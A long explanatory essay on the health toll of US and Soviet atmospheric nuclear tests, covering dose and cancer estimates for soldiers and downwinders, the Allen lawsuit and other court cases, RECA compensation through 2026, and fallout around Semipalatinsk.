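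Random error in the data behind the risk figure could make the estimate of 106 too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4, and the recorded doses may be further off. Film badges did not measure the dust that men breathed in or swallowed, although the Pentagon calculated that it added little to most men's doses. If radiation does no harm below some threshold, the true number is close to zero. If the real doses were twice the recorded ones, the number is about 210, which is still too small to detect.

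The risk was also uneven. The men at the 1953 Nevada series made up fewer than a tenth of all participants, but by Gladeck and Johnson's dose bands they received about a fifth of the total dose and so account for roughly twenty of the expected deaths. The Desert Rock V manoeuvres at tower shots took place that year.

Even if officials in the 1950s had given full weight to about a hundred deaths spread over half a century, they would not have stopped the programme, because they would have weighed those deaths against a possible nuclear war. The exposures that added little to the training are harder to defend. These numbers also explain why Congress later stopped requiring veterans with certain diseases to prove that a test had caused them.

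### Where the fallout came down

Some soldiers wore film badges, but almost no civilians downwind did, so researchers have had to estimate where the fallout landed before they could estimate those civilians' doses.

From October 1951 to November 1958, between 40 and 95 stations around the country caught falling particles on sheets of sticky gummed film, and laboratories measured the sheets' radioactivity. The National Cancer Institute later used these readings to estimate how much iodine-131 had fallen on each of 3,094 counties. The estimates are uncertain because researchers had to infer iodine-131 from total radioactivity and, since most counties had no station, estimate the fallout between stations.

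In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2023) mapped the fallout from 94 tests in New Mexico and Nevada, using squares about 10 kilometres across. For each test, they started with the size and height of the cloud ten minutes after the explosion and divided its radioactivity among nine million simulated particles. A computer model then moved these particles through the winds and rain of the next ten days, which weather scientists have reconstructed hour by hour from old observations.

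For tower shots, 59% of the model's county figures were within a factor of two of the Cancer Institute's, and 97% were within a factor of ten. That is good agreement for the country as a whole, but too imprecise to show what fell on a particular farm. For bombs that burst in the air, the usual assumptions about particle size produced fallout figures at least ten times too low. The researchers therefore widened the range of sizes until their results matched the Cancer Institute's figures, so the very close match is not independent evidence that the older map was right.

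The Cancer Institute's county map covers only the Nevada tests, whereas the new one also includes Trinity, the first explosion. Philippe and colleagues estimate that Trinity's fallout reached 46 of the 48 contiguous states within ten days, all except Washington and Oregon. In four of ten further simulations with slightly different weather, it reached 45. In 1945, radioactive particles contaminated strawboard made in Indiana and Iowa for packing X-ray film, which is physical evidence that the fallout traveled long distances.

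Headlines about fallout in 46 states can mislead, because instruments and models can detect amounts that pose very little danger. The map adds up substances that decay at very different rates, and the researchers warn that its totals do not translate directly into health risks. Nobody had warned people in New Mexico before the Trinity test. In 2020, Simon and his colleagues at the National Cancer Institute estimated doses there and thought the test might have caused several hundred cancers in the state, mostly of the thyroid.

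### Leukaemia among children in Utah

Official estimates after shot Harry put lifetime exposure in St George, a town of 4,500 people, at 2.5 to 6 R per person. The same calculation used for the soldiers gives between 9 and 22 extra cancer deaths, on top of more than a thousand that would occur anyway. Chance would shift that larger number by about thirty, more than the estimated extra deaths. Even at the lower estimate, the average resident's risk of fatal cancer from the exposure was about one in 500, four times the average soldier's. The calculation leaves out radioactive iodine in milk.

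Joseph Lyon and his colleagues (1979), in *Childhood Leukemias Associated with Fallout from Nuclear Testing*, looked for such harm in childhood leukaemia, the disease where it was most likely to appear. They compared Utah children who grew up during the Nevada tests with children born too early or too late to be exposed. In the counties with the most fallout, the exposed children were 2.44 times as likely to die of leukaemia.

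The study has the same weakness as the British one. Unexposed children in those counties had died of leukaemia at about half the national rate, for no known reason, while the rate among exposed children was slightly above the national figure. If the low rate was normal for southern Utah, fallout may have more than doubled it. If it was due to chance in a thinly populated area, the rate would have risen again without any fallout. Other childhood cancers showed no consistent link with fallout. Charles Land and two colleagues at the National Cancer Institute re-examined the question in 1984 with different mortality data and did not find the pattern.

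Both studies assumed that everybody in a county had received the same exposure. In *Leukemia in Utah and Radioactive Fallout from the Nevada Test Site* (1990), Walter Stevens and his colleagues instead estimated each person's bone marrow dose from where that person had lived. They compared 1,177 people who had died of leukaemia with 5,330 who had died of other causes. Over all ages and types of leukaemia, the link with dose was weak and not statistically significant. It was much stronger for deaths from acute leukaemia before 1964 among people who had been under 20 when the fallout came. Those with high doses had nearly eight times the risk of those with low doses.

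The last result is based on few deaths, and its margin of error runs from about 2 to 32. But it is more convincing than the Nevada result for soldiers, because researchers already knew from the Japanese bomb survivors that young people are especially sensitive and that acute leukaemia appears early. Fallout probably caused a small number of leukaemia cases in southern Utah, but researchers cannot tell which ones.

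### Iodine-131 and the thyroid

The case for harm is stronger for the thyroid, where children's doses were far larger. *A Cohort Study of Thyroid Disease in Relation to Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Kerber et al., 1993) followed people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. Doctors examined their necks in the 1960s and again in 1985 and 1986. The researchers estimated doses for 2,473 people by asking about the milk each had drunk as a child and where it came from. The average dose in Utah was 17 rad, and the highest was 460.

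The researchers found 19 thyroid tumours, some benign and some cancerous. The risk rose with dose, and the 169 people who had received more than 40 rad were 3.4 times as likely to have a tumour as those with little exposure. The risk of cancer alone also rose with dose, but that trend could have been due to chance. The researchers thought that fallout had caused between one and twelve of the 19 tumours. Parents had to remember what their children drank decades earlier, so the dose estimates for individuals may be badly wrong. Random errors of this kind usually make a link with dose harder to detect, but the researchers still found one.

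The National Cancer Institute published its estimates of thyroid doses across the country in 1997, more than a decade after Congress had asked for them. It used its county fallout map to calculate how much iodine-131 had passed from pasture into milk, and combined this with how much milk people of different ages drank. The average American received a thyroid dose of about 2 rad from the Nevada tests, and young children received several times as much. Some of the highest county averages were in Montana and Idaho, where few people had thought of themselves as downwinders before 1997. These counties were hundreds of miles from the test site, but rain had washed the fallout onto their pasture.

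In American Scientist, Simon, Bouville and Land put the likely number of resulting thyroid cancers at about 49,000, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. Almost all would be among people who were under 20 at the time. Most patients survive thyroid cancer, so far fewer would die, but many survivors have had surgery and take hormone tablets for life.

The Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council reviewed these estimates in 1999. They accepted the national total as reasonable but considered the county figures too uncertain to estimate any individual's dose. They also advised against screening the public for thyroid cancer, which gave little comfort to people who had learned of their exposure forty years late. The advice was medically sound because screening finds many harmless lumps, and the operations that follow can do more harm than the tumours would have done.

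If the estimate of 49,000 is anywhere near right, iodine in milk caused far more illness than all the soldiers' exposures combined, and a warning about milk could have prevented most of that illness.

### A much higher estimate of deaths

The economist Keith Meyers reached a far larger number in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2017), concluding that the Nevada tests contributed to at least 340,000 deaths between 1951 and 1973. He tested whether a county's death rate rose after it received more fallout, rather than starting from doses and risk figures. He used the Cancer Institute's estimates of iodine-131 for each county and year, and statistical methods common in economics.

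The dose-based method gives nothing like this. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations*, a recent study of people near the Soviet test site, cites an external dose of only about 0.05 rem from the Nevada tests. If that was the average for some 160 million Americans, then

160,000,000 × 0.05 rem × 8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem = 6,400 deaths.

Fatal thyroid cancers might add a few thousand. Meyers's lowest figure is therefore more than thirty times as high. He also counted deaths only up to 1973, before most cancers from the 1950s fallout would have had time to develop.

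Part of the gap arises because Meyers included deaths from every cause, whereas the sum covers only cancer. His method could also pick up effects that the dose models leave out, such as harm to unborn children or harm from substances in food other than iodine. But these differences would have to be enormous to close the gap. Otherwise, for his estimate to be right, either Americans must have received about thirty times as much radiation as the measurements suggest, or each rem must have been about thirty times as deadly as research on bomb survivors implies.

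The studies of soldiers cannot detect 106 deaths, but they could detect a much larger number. If each rem were thirty times as deadly, the tests would have killed more than 3,000 participants, raising cancer deaths about 7% above normal. The increase would have been greater in the five series that the National Academies studied, where doses were above average. Yet cancer mortality there was only 2% higher than among other veterans, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison is not conclusive, because the soldiers were adults who did not rely on local milk, and infants may be much more vulnerable.

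Meyers's method seems more likely to have picked up something besides radiation. Fallout was heaviest where it rained, and it often fell on farming counties in the West and the Great Plains, which were changing quickly in those years. When young families leave a county, for example, its population gets older and its death rate rises even if nobody's health gets worse. Meyers compared each county with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between places but not changes that coincided with the fallout.

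His estimate justifies looking more closely at deaths outside Utah and Nevada, because long-term data on cancer mortality there are still limited. But it conflicts with too much other evidence to be accepted as a death toll. Around ten thousand deaths from the Nevada tests fits the known doses much better, though the true number could be several times higher or lower.

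## Lawsuits, compensation and apology in the United States

If the Nevada tests caused around ten thousand deaths, nobody can tell which deaths those were. That was one difficulty for the veterans and downwinders who began suing over their cancers in the late 1970s, because an injured person normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. Anyone who sues the United States also needs its consent. Congress gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of federal employees, but the government used the act's exceptions to defeat nearly every claim over the tests.

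### The soldiers' suits

In 1950, the year Truman approved the Nevada site, the Supreme Court decided *Feres v. United States*, a suit over a soldier who had died in a barracks fire. It held that the 1946 act does not cover injuries that members of the armed forces suffer in the course of their service. One reason was that Congress already provided them with pensions and disability benefits. This rule, the Feres doctrine, plainly barred the Marines at shot Badger from suing, because they had entered the trenches on duty, under orders they could not refuse.

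Some veterans sued the companies and universities that had helped run the tests. In October 1984 Congress turned all such suits, including those already under way, into suits against the United States. The government had promised to reimburse its contractors, so the public would have paid either way, but the veterans now faced all the government's defences and could no longer get a jury trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the change in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987).

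Others argued that the government should have warned them after they left the service. Alice Broudy's husband, a Marine major, took part in exercises at two Nevada nuclear tests in 1957 and left the Marines in 1960. Nobody told him that the radiation might have harmed him. Doctors found that he had lymphatic cancer in 1976, and he died the next year.

The court rejected her claim and those of the other participants without deciding whether Feres applied. It relied on the discretionary-function exception, which bars suits over decisions that call for a judgment about policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". A person hit by a government driver who runs a red light can sue, but a person harmed by a fault that went unnoticed because an agency decided to carry out fewer safety inspections usually cannot.

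The judges had a reasonable point about warnings. When the Pentagon began tracing participants in 1977, the work cost $6 million a year at first, and nobody knew what to tell each man about his risk. A warning can also frighten healthy people into tests and treatment that harm them, which is why experts later advised against screening the public for thyroid cancer. But the Ninth Circuit held that the exception applied even if no official had considered these problems or thought about giving a warning at all. The Army's wish to keep its soldiers uninformed also helped the government's case, because the judges accepted in a footnote that studying reactions to the bomb had required complete control over what the troops knew.

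### The trial of *Allen v. United States*

Downwinders were civilians, so the Feres doctrine did not apply to them. In August 1979 they brought a suit that grew to 1,192 plaintiffs. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided 24 claims that lawyers for both sides had chosen as typical. He heard 98 witnesses in the autumn of 1982 and took another 17 months to reach a judgment.

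Jenkins found that government staff had been negligent in measuring fallout and in telling people about it, but he did not hold the government liable for choosing to test in Nevada. Some of the most damaging evidence came from a training manual with instructions for site workers to wash contaminated skin with soap and launder their clothes three times in hot water. It recommended Tide, an ordinary household detergent. On the day of shot Harry, the monitor Frank Butrico showered repeatedly and changed his clothes, but nobody advised residents of St George to do the same.

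The staff could also have told farmers to give their cows stored feed for a few weeks, or parents to use powdered milk. The AEC's booklets already advised people to open their windows against the blast and put away their binoculars, so a proper warning about fallout would have needed only a few more sentences. Jenkins wrote that "there is just nothing wrong with telling the American people the truth".

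It was harder to prove what had caused the cancers. Courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose that exposure multiplies a group's risk of a disease by R. The share of the group's cases that the exposure caused is then about

share = (R − 1) / R.

If nothing else is known about a patient, they pass the ordinary test only if R is above 2, meaning that the exposure more than doubled the risk. The table applies the formula to the estimates from the previous section, some of which appeared after the trial.

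| Group and disease | R | Share of cases due to radiation |
|---|---|---|
| People under 20 with high doses in Utah, early deaths from acute leukaemia | Nearly 8 | About 87% |
| Schoolchildren with thyroid doses above 40 rad, thyroid tumours | 3.4 | About 71% |
| Children in Utah's high-fallout counties, leukaemia deaths | 2.44 | About 59% |
| All residents of St George, cancer deaths | 1.01 to 1.02 | 1 to 2% |
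| All soldiers at the tests, cancer deaths | 1.002 | 0.2% |

Fallout may have killed between 9 and 22 people in St George, but if they died of common adult cancers, all their families would have lost in court under the ordinary test for causation.

Jenkins drew on older cases. In one from California, two hunters fired carelessly towards the same man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The man could not show whose gun it came from, so the court made each hunter prove that he had not fired it. In another, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. The court shifted the burden of proof to the motel, partly because its own negligence had removed the witness who could have explained the deaths. Jenkins thought the government was in the same position, since it had not measured how much radiation individual residents received. Each family still had to produce evidence connecting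 the illness with fallout, but the government then had to disprove the connection.

It was fair to compare the missing measurements with the missing lifeguard, but good measurements might not have helped many families. A film badge showing that an adult had received 3 rem would have suggested that something else probably caused a later tumour. The case of the hunters fits less well, because the two hunters were equally likely to have fired the pellet, while most cancers in southern Utah were far more likely to have been caused by something other than fallout.

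Jenkins rejected 14 of the 24 claims. *Atomic Test Case*, Andersen's report for Time magazine, put the awards at $2.66 million for ten claims. The appeals court later counted nine successful claims and one still open. All the leukaemia cases succeeded, along with one case of thyroid cancer and one of breast cancer. Apart from the breast cancer case, this is roughly what one would expect from the table. Only one of the ten patients was still alive, Jacqueline Sanders, who had watched the tests from St George at the age of six and later developed thyroid cancer.

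### The appeal

Jenkins had found the government liable by distinguishing high-level planning, which was immune from suit, from carrying out a plan, which was not. Judge Christensen had reasoned similarly when he let the sheep ranchers sue in 1955. A few weeks after Jenkins's judgment, the Supreme Court rejected the distinction in *Varig Airlines*, a case about aircraft inspections. It held that immunity depends on the kind of decision, whatever the rank of the person who makes it.

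Three Tenth Circuit judges therefore ruled for the government in *Allen v. United States* (1987). The AEC had approved a safety plan and an information plan for every series of tests, and nobody had shown that its staff had departed from them. The judges treated the plans as policy because writing them meant weighing safety against cost, staffing and public alarm. Judge James Logan wrote that the plaintiffs' whole case was that the government could have made better plans, which he said was "probably correct" but not enough to make the government liable.

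The judges did not rule on whether fallout had caused the cancers, so no higher court reviewed Jenkins's reasoning about causation. *Roberts v. United States* (1989), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, records that the Supreme Court declined to hear this case and the veterans' case in 1988.

Logan argued that courts should not second-guess decisions in which officials had balanced public safety against national security. His argument is persuasive for the choice of Nevada or Eisenhower's approval of shot Climax, but much less so for advice about laundry and milk, because giving it would not have delayed any tests.

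The ruling also gives agencies an incentive to write fewer specific safety instructions, because an agency risks liability when its staff disobey one. If the AEC had ordered its monitors to sample local dairies, the families of St George might have had a case when Butrico bought his milk in shops instead.

Judge Monroe McKay, who had dissented in the sheep case, felt bound by *Varig Airlines* but disliked the result. He wrote that the old rule that "the king can do no wrong" still applied to all but the most trivial matters. He argued that the tests were done for the benefit of the whole country but only the cancer victims bore the harm, and that only Congress could change that.

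### Compensation without proof of cause

Congress had already begun to help the veterans in 1984, when it required the Veterans Administration to write rules for judging radiation claims. But a veteran still needed an estimate of his dose, and most men at the 1953 tests had never worn a film badge. In 1988 Congress dropped that requirement for 13 types of cancer. A veteran who had taken part in a test and later developed one of them no longer had to prove that the test had caused it.

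The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 (RECA) did the same for downwinders. The Justice Department's guide to the programme, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, describes it as Congress's response after the appeals courts dismissed the lawsuits. Downwinders received $50,000, people who took part in tests on site $75,000, and uranium miners $100,000. A downwinder generally had to have lived for two years in a listed county of Utah, Nevada or Arizona during the 1950s tests, and to have developed a listed disease, such as leukaemia, multiple myeloma or cancer of the thyroid, breast or stomach.

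In the same act, Congress apologised on behalf of the nation to these people and their families for the hardships they had endured. It acknowledged that the government had exposed them to greater risk without their consent, for the sake of national security. Congress did not say that anyone had been negligent or dishonest.

Amendments in 2000 extended the compensation programme to more counties in Utah and Arizona, to workers who had milled or transported uranium ore, and to several more cancers, including those of the lung, colon and brain. Congress has since expanded the programme again, and a bill from August 2026 would expand it further.

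| Stage | Payment to a downwinder | Areas covered for fallout |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 act | $50,000 | Parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona |
| 2000 amendments | $50,000 | More counties in Utah and Arizona |
| 2025 renewal | $100,000 | All of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico; parts of Nevada and Arizona |
| 2026 bill, not law | $150,000 and some medical costs | Also Colorado, Montana, Guam and the rest of Nevada and Arizona |

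The payment doubled from $50,000 in 1990 to $100,000 in 2025, but consumer prices rose to about 2.4 times their 1990 level, so the later payment was worth less. Jenkins's 1984 awards averaged more than $250,000.

### The lapse of 2024 and the renewal

RECA expired in 2024, and the Justice Department stopped accepting new claims. In 2023 a bipartisan Senate majority had voted to expand the programme, but Republican leaders in the House refused to hold a vote, citing the cost. The programme returned in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill that passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). Republican leaders needed the vote of Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had campaigned for people living near radioactive waste from the wartime bomb project in St Louis.

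The renewed act covers waste sites in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, but not those in Ohio, Washington, New York or Pennsylvania. It also covers people in New Mexico who lived downwind of the Trinity test, which took place 80 years earlier. It still leaves out Montana, although some counties there had among the highest average thyroid doses in the country. The act's boundaries seem to reflect votes in Congress as well as evidence about fallout.

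Claimants have until 31 December 2027 to apply. On 17 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the renewed act. It had received over 67,000 claims since July 2025 and approved over 14,000. The awards averaged about $70,000, and some categories receive as little as $25,000. If every claim filed so far succeeded at that average, the total would be nearly $5 billion, less than the $7.7 billion that the Congressional Budget Office thought the programme could cost.

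Many people still do not qualify for compensation. Tina Cordova, who founded a group for New Mexico's downwinders, has a brother and a sister with skin and kidney cancer, which the program does not cover. In *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026), a report by the New Mexico radio station KANW, Representative Gabe Vasquez blames the short deadline for a wave of fraud by people who offer to file claims for a fee.

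Vasquez supports the new bill, H.R. 10115, which James Moylan of Guam introduced on 17 August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the claims deadline to 2042 and pay for medical expenses that no insurer had covered. Many claimants cannot find medical records from decades ago, so the bill would let them support their case with sworn statements from other people. It would also cover men who cleaned up Enewetak in the late 1970s or worked at the sites where American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland.

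Some of these changes, above all the addition of Montana, would make the programme fit the evidence better, but others would make it fit less well. The bill would add chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, on which radiation has little or no known effect. It would also move the end of the qualifying period for downwinders from 1962 to 1992, adding three decades when the United States tested only underground and released far less fallout.

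AIP's entry under the same title (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors, nine of them Democrats, and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when the Justice Department still listed $100,000 as the highest payment.

### Inquiries and admissions

*The Forgotten Guinea Pigs*, a 1980 House subcommittee report, accused the government of lying about the dangers of the tests. The accusation was much stronger than the 1990 apology, but it came from members of Congress judging the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer existed. The courts never accepted it. Judge Christensen found in 1982 that officials had deceived him about the sheep, but the appeals court overturned his ruling.

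The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had a stronger claim to speak for the government, because the president had appointed it and federal agencies searched their files on its behalf. In its 1995 report, the committee concluded that officials had been seriously concerned about long-term harm to servicemen before the tests of the 1950s began. It also published a 1959 Veterans Administration memorandum explaining why the agency had kept its plans for atomic medicine confidential in 1947. Officials had thought it "unwise to publicize unduly the probable adverse effects" of radioactive materials, because a bad public reaction might have held back the field. The word "probable" is hard to reconcile with the later defence that nobody had reason to expect such harm.

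When President Clinton received the report in October 1995, he apologised to the people the government had used in radiation experiments. Few of the people at the bomb tests had been research subjects, so his apology did not cover most atomic veterans, or the downwinders.

Officials still describe the payments in terms that suggest both a gift and money the government owed. In November 2026 the Justice Department called them "compassionate compensation" in one paragraph and "partial restitution" in another.

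### Who pays, and when

The payments came too late to influence the people who decided on the tests. Gordon Dean died in 1958 and Lewis Strauss in 1974, the year Congress abolished the AEC. But the delay may have mattered less than the fact that taxpayers paid instead of the AEC. At 3% interest, an agency that owed someone $50,000 in 1990 would have had to set aside about $17,000 in 1953. That would have been a serious expense for the AEC, but it had no such debt to budget for.

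An agency that has to pay for the harm it does has a reason to give that harm full weight, and it can still go ahead with anything worth the cost. The AEC had some power to pay for harm. It paid for horses that fallout had burned, and the families in *Allen* cited a policy report in which the AEC accepted responsibility for losses from radiation. The Tenth Circuit replied that an agency's promise could not override the immunity that Congress had kept.

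The threat of claims does not always make officials more careful, though. In the late 1940s it led them to plan confidential records and to hide the purpose of an advisory committee. An agency that expects to pay for proven harm has a reason to prevent harm, but it also has a reason to stop people from proving it. Jenkins's rule would have removed the reason to obstruct proof, because the government would have lost by failing to measure exposure. RECA also removes that reason, since claimants do not have to prove a dose. But Congress passed RECA after the tests had ended, so it could affect only later programmes, and their managers may assume that Congress will pay for any harm they do.

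The number of awards does not show how many people fallout harmed. RECA pays everyone in St George who meets the residence rule and has a listed cancer, although fallout caused only an estimated one or two in every hundred of the town's cancer deaths. The share must be lower still across whole states, where most people received much smaller doses. The awards also include uranium workers and people who lived near waste. But many people whom fallout did harm have received nothing, because they lived in a state RECA did not cover, died before 1990 without close relatives to claim for them, or never connected a thyroid cancer with the milk they drank as children.

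Congress set a flat sum, so the size of a payment does not show how much one person suffered. If fallout caused one or two in a hundred of the cancers that qualify, paying $100,000 to each patient comes to between $5 million and $10 million for every cancer that fallout caused. That is not far below the value that federal agencies now place on preventing one death when they assess a safety rule. If the AEC had had to pay that much from its own budget in the 1950s, its managers would have had a strong reason to warn people about fallout in milk.

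## The Semipalatinsk tests and the villages around them

The villagers around the Soviet test site, known as the Polygon, had no realistic way to sue over fallout. The site dates from 1947, but its radiation data stayed secret until 1992, so for decades they had no figures to argue from, according to the Kazakh doctor Saim Balmukhanov (2006), in *Medical Effects and Dosimetric Data from Nuclear Tests at Semipalatinsk*. The site covered 18,500 square kilometres of dry steppe, and fallout easily spread beyond it. Eight villages that American researchers later studied were between 106 and 233 kilometres from the firing area, within the 150 miles (about 240 kilometres) that Stafford Warren had wanted to keep empty after Trinity.

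By 1949 the United States had been the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and the Soviet Union was still recovering from the German invasion. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who joined the hydrogen-bomb project in 1948 and later became a dissident, believed he was helping "to make the country strong enough to ensure peace" (quoted in *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb* on the biographical website sakharov.space). For people who thought this way, the gain from ending the American monopoly was enormous.

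### The first test and the village of Dolon

At seven in the morning on 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union exploded a 22-kiloton bomb 30 metres above the ground. The yield and height were almost the same as at Trinity, but the weather was worse. It was raining, and the wind several kilometres up blew at 40 to 60 kilometres an hour, with stronger gusts. The cloud travelled north-east over the village of Dolon and into the Altai region of Russia. The rain added significantly to the fallout, according to *Population Health in Regions Adjacent to the Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site* (Logachev, Mikhalikhina and colleagues, 1998), a study by two Russian institutes with access to the archives.

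The total outdoor dose near Dolon was 224 R, about 37 times the official estimate for St George after shot Harry. The cloud reached the village in a little over two hours, so by the decay formula used for St George, the first reading there would have been around 20 R an hour. At Lokot, farther along the cloud's track, the total was 31 R.

The political scientist Kassenova (2009) writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the people running the test knew rain and wind would increase the danger to local residents, but she cites no document for this. If she is right, their decision to go ahead is very hard to defend. Waiting a few days for dry weather would hardly have prolonged an American monopoly that had already lasted four years, and the American experts who considered Nevada as a test site a year later wanted to be nearly certain of dry weather.

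A warning would have helped too. An adobe house cuts gamma rays from fallout by a factor of about 13. For a villager who normally spent half the day outdoors, staying inside for the first 24 hours would have reduced the total external dose by about a third. But a warning would have revealed an upcoming secret test, and officials may have cared more about hiding the bomb from the United States than about protecting villagers.

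Survey teams measured the fallout outside the site between 5 and 13 September. From then on, officials had evidence that a bomb exploded near the ground could heavily contaminate a village a hundred kilometres away.

### How large was the dose at Dolon?

Dose estimates for Dolon differ by a factor of nine or more. Several come from *Workshop on dosimetry of the population* (Lindholm, Simon and colleagues, 2002), the published papers of a 2001 meeting. Another comes from Balmukhanov, whose figures *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing* (Makhijani, 2022) quotes. Makhijani's paper was written for a campaign against nuclear weapons.

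| Estimate | Dose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakh authorities | 450 rem | Highest individual dose, largely from iodine-131 |
| Balmukhanov, 1990 | 280 rem | Dose to about 1,000 residents |
| Logachev and colleagues | 130 to 150 rad | External radiation only |
| Yu. S. Stepanov and two colleagues, 2001 | 90 rem | External radiation, adjusted for its effect on the whole body |
| Chromosome study, 2001 | Under 50 rad | Average for men from several villages |

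The two Russian estimates are closer than they look, because Stepanov's group also put the external dose at 150 rad but then multiplied it by 0.6 to allow for the body's shielding of its inner organs.

Most of the remaining gap comes from iodine in milk. In 1998 Logachev and colleagues estimated that children in Dolon had received 8,000 rad to the thyroid. Under the rules of the time for combining doses to different organs, a thyroid dose counted about a twentieth as much as the same dose to the whole body, so 8,000 rad would add 400 rem, which is most of the Kazakh figure. But at the 2001 workshop Stepanov, who had worked on the 1998 report, presented estimates of only 100 to 220 rad for children aged one or two, and less for older ones. These would add at most 11 rem.

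The physics supports a lower thyroid dose. Most of the heavy grains that fall within about a hundred kilometres of an explosion do not stick to grass, and the iodine in them dissolves poorly, so less of it reaches the milk. But the exact amount is hard to model at that distance, and Stepanov thought his own thyroid figures were close to the upper limit.

The chromosome study suggests that the external estimates may be too high as well. Radiation can make chromosomes exchange pieces, and some of these exchanges remain visible in blood cells for decades. Researchers examined blood from about 60 men in villages under the 1949 cloud and 40 from an uncontaminated district and found the exchanges equally common in both. They calculated that the method would have detected an average dose of 50 rad among the older men.

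This evidence is useful because it does not depend on old Soviet measurements. But only 13 of the men came from Dolon, and only about half of the group belonged to the generation exposed in 1949. Some of the altered cells may also have disappeared, as seems to have happened in people exposed in an accident in Brazil. In the same project, inherited mutations in certain stretches of DNA were 1.8 times as common among children of exposed parents as in the comparison families, although this does not provide a dose.

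An external dose of roughly 50 to 150 rad fits most of the evidence. The estimate of 450 rem depends on a thyroid dose estimate that Stepanov later reduced by a factor of about forty or more. Even Stepanov's 90 rem is a very large dose for a civilian. At the Advisory Committee's risk rate, it would cause about 70 extra cancer deaths among 1,000 people. Fallout from the Harry test would have caused 9 to 22 extra cancer deaths in St George, which had more than 4,000 residents.

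### A second bomb near the ground

On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union exploded a 38-kiloton bomb, again at a height of 30 metres. This time the weather was dry. Winds at different heights carried the upper part of the cloud south-east and the lower part south-west.

The village of Kainar was lucky to receive a total outdoor dose of only 9 R, as a spot 30 kilometres to the north-east received 107 R. Lindholm and colleagues include an estimate of 92 rad for the small settlement of Akbulak. The fallout might just as easily have missed Akbulak and landed on Kainar. Officials had the 1949 survey by then, so they could no longer claim not to know what such a bomb might do.

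### The hydrogen bomb of August 1953

The next large danger to the villages came from a hydrogen bomb that Sakharov had helped design. It yielded 400 kilotons, about eighteen times as much as the 1949 bomb, and its designers also placed it on a 30-metre tower. The United States had set off a larger hydrogen device in the Pacific nine months earlier, but that device was far too bulky to use as a weapon.

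Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that the scientists realised only late in the preparations that the fallout would reach villages. Officials chose to move the people in a hurry rather than postpone the test. Logachev and colleagues describe a more orderly process, in which the organisers learned from earlier explosions near the ground and chose early evacuation as their main safety measure. Both accounts may be true, since the organisers could have planned the evacuation before the test but started it late.

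By then delay would also have been embarrassing. On 8 August, four days before the test, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Advance's *On This Day* reports that the scientists heard him on the radio at the test site. Sakharov remembered that they were already under too much strain for the speech to make them more nervous. The announcement shows how much the leadership wanted to be seen to have caught up, but it does not prove that officials rejected a delay for that reason.

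They fired the bomb on 12 August. Sakharov watched from 45 kilometres away, then drove to ground zero in dustproof overalls. On the way he saw a steppe eagle that the flash had burned and blinded. The cloud moved south-east over Sarzhal, 112 kilometres from the firing area, and on towards Karaul, which many documents call Abai. The total outdoor dose was 246 R at Sarzhal and 972 R at a place called Tailan.

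The authorities had moved people out of Sarzhal and Karaul. The residents of Sarzhal came back after 19 days, which by the decay formula was long enough to avoid about two-thirds of the outdoor dose. If they had stayed and sheltered indoors about as much as the people of Dolon, they would have received around 150 rad, enough to make some of them acutely ill. The evacuation was therefore a much better precaution than anything the authorities had done in 1949.

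The villagers returned too early and then received about 42 rad, most of it within a year, although the Soviet limit was 15 R a year. This figure excludes any dose they received before their return, and according to a Bowdoin College account of the tests, fallout reached some people during the evacuation. At Karaul, Logachev and colleagues put the dose after the return at 13 rad, while Stepanov's group put it at 23.

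The organisers could also have reduced the danger by exploding the bomb higher above the ground. In August 1957 they exploded a 520-kiloton bomb, larger than the one in 1953, at a height of 1,900 metres, and the most exposed settlements received about 2 rad. A burst at that height in 1953 would have required a bomb that an aircraft could drop, and preparing one would probably have delayed the test. How much a few months' delay mattered depends on how likely the Soviet leaders thought war was. But the 1953 test was the first of a new design, which could not have become a working arsenal at once, whatever the result.

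### Two deaths in November 1955

The Soviet Union dropped its next major hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. The nuclear weapons historian Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Sakharov's turning point* that it also halved the planned yield of 3 megatons, partly to limit fallout. Exploding the bomb high above the ground protected the villages from radioactive dust, but the blast was now the greater danger.

On the first attempt, on 20 November, clouds covered the target after the bomber had taken off, and the crew had to land on an icy runway with the bomb on board. Two days later the sky was clear, but a layer of warm air lay above the cooler air near the ground. Shock waves travel faster in warm air, so this layer bent the shock wave back towards the ground, where it lost strength more slowly than usual. The meteorologists had noticed the warm layer and approved the test anyway.

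The shock wave buried six soldiers in a shelter 36 kilometres from the explosion and killed one of them. In a village 60 kilometres away, people had gone outside after the flash to look at the cloud, leaving a two-year-old girl behind with her toy blocks. The roof fell in and killed her. Both deaths appear in the official record and in Sakharov's memoirs, though the two accounts differ over whether the girl was in a house or a shelter. Logachev and colleagues also list a broken thigh, two spinal injuries and 42 people hurt by flying glass.

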